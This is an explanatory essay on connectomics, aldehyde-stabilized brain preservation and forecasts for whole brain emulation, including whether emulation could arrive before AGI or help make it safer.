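Hayworth thought that slow tracing was holding back all of connectomics, because machines could image tissue much faster than people and software could trace the neurons in it. In a 2013 review that Hayworth quoted to Muehlhauser, Moritz Helmstaedter called this mismatch the "analysis gap". Every study until then had taken thousands to tens of thousands of hours of human labour. Planned projects, such as a column of mouse cortex or a fish's brain, would each take several hundred thousand hours.

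Software now does most of the tracing. For the male fly, the team used flood-filling networks, a kind of neural network that starts inside a neuron and spreads outward until it reaches the cell's edge. People then proofread the result, looking for places where the software wrongly joined two neurons or missed a branch. According to *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour*, better automation reduced the proofreading for a fly's central brain from about 2,000 person-years to about 30.

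The gap between tracing time and imaging time has also narrowed. In 2017 Xu and colleagues wrote that tracing could take 100 to 1,000 times as many person-years as imaging took machine-years. The male fly needed about 7.6 machine-years of imaging and 44 person-years of proofreading, roughly six times as many. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, proofreading took 88,000 hours, or about half an hour per neuron, compared with about four hours for the hemibrain. Part of that drop comes from the many small, repetitive cells in the fly's visual system, which the hemibrain mostly left out.

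Costs have fallen even further. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original *C. elegans* connectome cost $16,500 to reconstruct, against roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But a mouse has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a fly, according to *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics*. Reconstructing 100 million neurons at $100 each would cost $10 billion, and proofreading them at half an hour each would take 25,000 person-years. Both figures are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard proofreading as an important bottleneck for mammalian neurons.

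Hayworth expected finer images and better algorithms to make tracing fully automatic. They have made it far cheaper, but people still have to check the results. Full automation may not depend on finer images. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. They can also label each neuron differently with protein "barcodes". Software can then match fragments of the same cell even where it cannot follow the branch between them. If this works across a whole brain, a few ambiguous cuts will matter much less.

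### The mouse in 2026

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. The best-known mammalian map, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or one five-hundredth of the brain. Google Research's September 2026 announcement of the male fly map, *A connectomics milestone*, mentions continuing work on mice and fish. Berg and colleagues, explaining why they chose flies to study sex differences, call mapping the entire circuitry of such behaviour in rodents "intractable".

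Davi Bock, whom Hayworth named in 2014 as a leader of the field, has moved away from projects on this scale. His laboratory took FlyWire's 21 million images. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he now wants to provide smaller, comparative studies for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than find another "Mount Everest" to map.

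The observatory does not seem to exist. Janelia used seven FIB-SEMs to image the male fly, not hundreds, and the cheap mass-produced machine was never made. Nobody seems to have funded the whole project, but the parts that laboratories did develop went fairly well. The least tested part is still cutting a whole, heavily stained mammalian brain into cubes.

### A prize for preserving brains

A laboratory can stain and image a mouse brain soon after the animal dies, but a person who hopes for uploading may have to wait a century, so the brain must also survive storage. Cryonics companies had been storing people at very low temperatures for decades. In their published images, the antifreeze chemicals had shrunk the tissue so badly that Hayworth could not tell whether it was traceable, meaning that someone could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

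In 2010 Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Prize, with $100,000 from a donor who was then anonymous. Entrants had to preserve a whole mammal brain so that its connectome remained traceable and would very likely last at least 100 years. The prize offered a smaller award for an animal such as a rabbit and a larger one for an animal such as a pig.

The winning method was aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), which a researcher at the Californian company 21st Century Medicine developed with her colleague Greg Fahy. It combines the standard techniques of neuroscience and cryonics:

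1. The operator pumps glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through the brain's blood vessels. It links proteins into a firm mesh and stops decay almost at once.
2. Over several hours, the operator gradually adds antifreeze until it makes up about 65% of the solution. Because the tissue is already fixed, there is time to do this slowly enough to avoid shrinkage.
3. The brain cools to about −130°C and becomes a glass-like solid without forming ice.

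Fixation alone keeps a brain's structure for years, but some molecules drift or degrade. Freezing without enough antifreeze produces ice crystals that tear cells. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) avoids both problems, but it makes biological revival very unlikely because the glutaraldehyde it uses is deadly.

The inventor, who later founded the preservation company Nectome, describes Hayworth's inspection in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched her preserve, cool and rewarm a rabbit and a pig over three long days, and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and imaged the tissue himself at Janelia, at voxel sizes of 8 and 16 nm. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist and a major contributor to FlyWire, joined him as a judge. The rabbit won the small-mammal prize, worth US$26,735 according to Gizmodo,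 and the pig won the large-mammal prize in 2018.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* presents the evidence the judges used. Hayworth saw no ice damage as the pig's brain warmed from −135°C. He chose one site pseudo-randomly in each of four sections, and imaged several others with similar results. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary research tissue, and the neurons' branches appeared traceable. He saw some abnormal clumps of lipid but did not think they would interfere with tracing. The four main volumes total about 22,000 cubic microns, less than a fifth of one cube in his proposed observatory. They are good evidence that the typical tissue was well preserved, but such a small sample could easily miss scattered areas that the chemicals had failed to reach.

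### Hayworth's case for hospitals

A month before the pig brain won the prize, Hayworth (2018) argued in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* that hospitals should develop ASC into a procedure for terminally ill patients. He made much of his case through a short story, in which a man learns in 2030 that he has early Alzheimer's disease, chooses to undergo ASC in 2032, before the worst of his decline, and wakes as an emulation in 2098. While he is under general anaesthetic, surgeons connect his blood vessels to a pump and kill him with fixative, using X-rays to check whether it is reaching every part of his brain.

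The safeguards are the most practical part of the proposal. An independent organisation would cool and rewarm the body several times, scan it for damage and take tiny samples from many brain regions for electron microscopy. If the samples passed, it would certify to the patient's health insurer that full payment is warranted. This would protect patients against incompetent preservation, but it could not show that revival will ever be possible. Hayworth's argument that the preserved structure holds a person's memories rests on the same theories of synaptic storage as his argument for uploading.

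### The minutes after death

The law does not currently allow what Hayworth proposed. Doctors may prescribe lethal drugs to some terminally ill patients, but nobody may pump fixative into a patient before legal death. Nectome's founder therefore spent nine years adapting ASC to work after the heart stops. Once blood stops flowing, the small vessels begin to fail, and the chemicals no longer reach all the tissue.

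She had originally hoped for a two-hour window, but she says experiments on rats reduced it to twelve minutes, even with a blood thinner. Nectome's 2026 preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, reports success in a pig whose surgery took four and a half minutes, and the resulting three-dimensional images appear traceable. The best human brain she has preserved came from a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease, whom she began to perfuse about 90 minutes after death. Some regions received no fixative. Hayworth examined images from a region that had received it and did not think it was traceable.

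Nectome has a financial interest in these results. It sells preservation, and it received a $550,000 investment after Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched it preserve a rat's brain five minutes after the heart stopped. As a safeguard, Critch picked the slices at random and took them to an outside laboratory, but the laboratory cut them into sections 90 nm thick, a much coarser test than Hayworth's. Nectome had a commercial reason to prefer a two-hour window, so its founder's pessimism about delay is more credible than her optimism about the pig.

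Researchers outside Nectome have met the same difficulty. One team perfused the brains of 77 human donors to try to improve the procedure, which several earlier studies had found works less well the longer the delay after death. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* reports a more encouraging result, with electron microscopy comparable to that of perfused animals when death had occurred less than four hours earlier. But that comparison concerns the tissue's general appearance, and a sample can look well preserved under the microscope without being traceable from synapse to synapse.

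Starting the procedure before the heart stops, as in Hayworth's story, would avoid the time limit. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports a survey of 334 American physicians, of whom 44% supported starting this early for patients who combine preservation with assisted dying, and 29% opposed it. In the same survey, 71% would let terminal patients take blood thinners to improve preservation.

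## Forecasts and surveys: when emulation might come, and whether AI comes first

Hayworth has been more willing to rule out dates for human emulation than to predict one. His most definite date is 2110. He wrote in his 2010 essay that uploading would "likely be commonplace" by then, and Goldstein's 2012 profile gives the same year. An extract in Fight Aging!'s *A Profile of Kenneth Hayworth, Brain Preservation Prize Founder* adds his view that uploading is an enormous engineering challenge but needs no "radically new science and technologies". According to Air & Space Magazine, even his most optimistic scenario required at least 50 years.

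In 2014 Hayworth told Muehlhauser not to expect significant progress for "the next decade or two". In a December 2015 draft for the magazine *Skeptic*, he wrote that uploading might take centuries, and that anyone promising that it would be widely available within a few decades was "either mistaken or lying". The 2014 remark is compatible with a date of 2110, since it leaves some 75 years after those two decades, but "centuries" is a much looser claim. His 2018 story about a man who wakes as an emulation in 2098 is fiction, so its date is not a forecast.

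Hayworth seems to have offered no new date since. In a 2024 episode of the London Futurists podcast, *The case for brain preservation*, he argued for preserving people until uploading is possible. In 2025 Aspirational Neuroscience, a community he runs, was offering $100,000 to anyone who could read one nontrivial memory from a static map of synapses, according to Brain Inspired's *Decoding Memories*. An uploaded person would need a lifetime of memories, so a prize for reading just one suggests he still thinks the field is at an early stage.

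### Sandberg's model

Anders Sandberg put numbers on the question in the same year as the interview. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures by drawing each uncertain quantity at random. Each run has five steps:

1. Choose how much biological detail an emulation needs, usually something close to the electrical behaviour of individual neurons. This fixes the required computing power, C.
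2. Choose a hardware budget, B, between a million and a billion dollars.
3. Fit a curve, M(t), to a random sample of historical data on computing power per dollar. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Choose a year within the next 30 when serious research begins.
5. From that year, add a random delay for scanning (typically about ten years) and another for neuroscience (with a much wider spread).

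Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For example, if hardware is ready in 2058, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2049, the run gives 2058. Sandberg projected computing power in three ways.

| Projection of computing power | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
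| Growth that levels off (main version) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| The same, fitted to an older dataset | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The medians count only the runs in which emulation arrives. More than half the runs in the second version fail, so its median over all runs would be "never". Changing the computing curve also moves the date by half a century, because hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of the main version's runs, compared with 35% for neuroscience and 8% for scanning.

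That emphasis on hardware now looks misplaced. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), argues that the main obstacle is getting enough biological data to set each model neuron's parameters correctly. This falls under Sandberg's neuroscience step, which he considered the hardest to estimate. Sandberg also assumed the problem has a solution, and warned that his results were in many ways just his own guesses combined.

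Sandberg and Hayworth almost agree about the near term. The main version of Sandberg's model puts the chance of emulation arriving before 2040 at 2.4%, if it ever arrives. Hayworth's claim is stronger, because he ruled out significant progress as well as success. Sandberg explains why this difference matters. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, emulations of small animals will give plenty of warning, but if neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress. Twenty years without apparent progress would therefore be weak evidence about whether emulation will arrive in 2064 or 2164.

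### What neuroscientists expect

A decade later, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed two groups of neuroscientists. The first had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 33 of the 273 researchers reached replied (12.1%). The second came from the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3%). Of the 312 respondents, 230 finished the questionnaire.

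Survey respondents were asked to imagine that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the method that won Hayworth's prize, had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal. Their median probability that somebody could, in principle, read any long-term memories from such a brain was 41%. Answers clustered near 10% and near 75%.

They gave a median probability of 40% that an emulation built from such a brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if researchers had activity recordings only from other members of its species. The figure rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded that particular animal's brain cells. The difference roughly measures how much the lack of a recording stage lowers the chance of success for Hayworth's sequence of preserving, scanning and simulating.

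The survey also asked by which year there would have been an emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's date for human emulation is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so "2125" covers anything from about 2110 to 2137. Hayworth's 2110 is still more optimistic than the typical answer, because he was predicting common use rather than the first case.

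A survey like this can show what a field believes and how much its members disagree, but not that emulation is possible. Nobody has a record of successful predictions on the subject, and some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The engram researchers were more doubtful than the conference group about decoding memories (a median of 30% against 50%), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. Two of the authors also have a stake in the subject, since Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why we should abolish death.

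People who work on emulation tend to give earlier dates. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Schons suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and conditional on first emulating a much smaller brain, and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals. Such a model might do a person's job, but it would not be the copy of a particular person that Hayworth wanted.

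### The argument about which comes first

These forecasts would matter little to MIRI if AI built from scratch arrived long before emulation. Whether it would was still in dispute in 2014. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued in debates with MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that emulations would probably be the first machines to match people in all areas. His reasoning, close to the Roadmap's, was that one can copy software without understanding it. Yudkowsky expected AI built from scratch to come first.

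They also disagreed about whether speeding up emulation would be wise. In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom wrote that emulations might inherit human motives and that their abilities would be easier to anticipate than those of an alien AI. But research on emulation could instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's values. Participants in the workshop that Salamon and Muehlhauser reported on in 2011 advised against hastening emulation for a similar reason.

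Bostrom added that emulation would not remove the danger from AI, because people or emulations would probably still build AI. Humanity would then face two risky transitions instead of one. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries 10%. Developing emulation first is safer only if the emulations' help reduces the later risk from AI below about 22%, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30.

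Hayworth took no side in this debate, but one can build an argument for AI first from what he told Muehlhauser:

1. Scientists will understand the brain deeply, at every level, well before they can emulate a human.
2. That understanding will include the methods by which the brain learns, remembers and reasons.
3. A programmer can use a general method without scanning anyone's brain or recovering anyone's memories.
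4. Companies will have strong reasons to use such methods as soon as they learn of them.
5. Brain-inspired AI will therefore probably arrive before human emulation.

The third step is the most persuasive. ACT-R is already a computer program, and as Hayworth pointed out, an ACT-R model of sentence parsing does parse sentences. The first step is the easiest to attack, for the reason Hanson gave, but even someone who only copies a brain has to learn how individual neurons and synapses behave. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth wrote that the case for uploading assumes complete knowledge of how neurons and synapses function, gained from decades of "side" experiments.

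A recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming deep understanding at every level. Some parts of the brain will be much easier to emulate than others, so researchers will have many partial emulations before they have a whole one, and AI developers could use any powerful ones. The essay considers it implausible that a large project could keep this work secret until it was finished. It concedes that some work may be harmless or even helpful, such as connectomics that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning methods.

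### AI and emulation in late 2026

AI did move ahead, but by a route not foreseen in this argument. Today's leading systems are large artificial neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text and other data, and then by trial and error on tasks. Their basic units are loosely modelled on neurons, but developers built them without a connectome or a theory of human memory. Schons compares them to airplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Hayworth had used the Wright brothers to argue that uploaders should learn the principles of thought before copying a brain, but AI developers have built capable systems without waiting for neuroscientists to discover those principles.

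AGI now looks likely to arrive before human emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 online memo, predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. This is one writer's guess, but even the later limit, 2046, is slightly before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

Could AI then shorten the road to emulation? Schons doubts that it would help equally at every stage, because much of the work consists of handling tissue, and chemistry sets the pace. The memo estimates how long the physical steps would take if a superintelligent AI did all the thinking:

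| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Grow neurons and learn how they respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

Done one after another, these take 7 to 20 months. The memo's rough calculations were made with the AI model Claude, and the first row is especially uncertain. Most current models keep the strength of every synapse fixed, so they can't form new memories. To build models that can, researchers must learn how synapses change over hours and days. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

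Hayworth estimated in 2015 that 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes would need ten years to image one human brain. The memo suggests that with expansion microscopy, 16,000 much cheaper light microscopes could do it in one year, if engineers can combine the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another.

If AGI arrives in about five years and the memo is roughly right about the delay, someone could emulate a person in the early 2030s. That is within the two decades in which Hayworth thought it "ludicrous" to expect significant progress. His forecast, like the neuroscientists' dates, makes most sense if people keep doing the research at about their present speed. None of the survey's six sections dealt with AI.

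### Emulation as a route to safer AI

Shorter AI timelines have made some people more eager to speed up emulation. The Foresight Institute, which held a 2023 workshop on the subject chaired by Sandberg, says emulations could provide "human-aligned software intelligence" that might lessen the risk from AGI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, describes uploading safety researchers and running them faster instead of trying to make them more productive. A copy of a trusted person might also come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model does. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a related hope, that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values.

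The plan depends on how fast emulations run. Salamon calculated that a four-year head start would yield four thousand years of safety work, assuming emulations ran a thousand times faster than a brain. The later part of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the limit at about five times human speed on its reference hardware. The simulation must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At ten times human speed, this leaves 10 microseconds for each update, but the calculations alone take about 11, and the chips also need time to exchange signals. At five times human speed, the four-year head start would yield only 20 years of work.

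Cost is the next difficulty. The memo estimates that one emulation would run on about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour. Even at full speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional. Better hardware and simpler models could greatly reduce this cost, but they would probably make ordinary AI cheaper too.

An emulation might also be untrustworthy. Common drugs alter mood and memory through small chemical changes, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses could differ from the original person in similar ways. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* warns that if researchers filled the gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model to perform well, the emulation might become more capable and less human. Schons began his research hoping that emulation would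 make AI safer, but he is now less certain because AI is advancing so quickly.

The two critical essays disagree about how much harm the research could do. The net-harmful essay accepts that a complete emulation would be mostly aligned with human values, but warns that partial successes would speed up AI. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The memo's smaller estimate seems more plausible for now, because AI developers have needed little from neuroscience so far. But the memo also predicts little benefit, because emulations would probably arrive too late to help unless governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI and kept to the agreement for a year or more. It estimates about a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a halt and emulations turn out to be useful.
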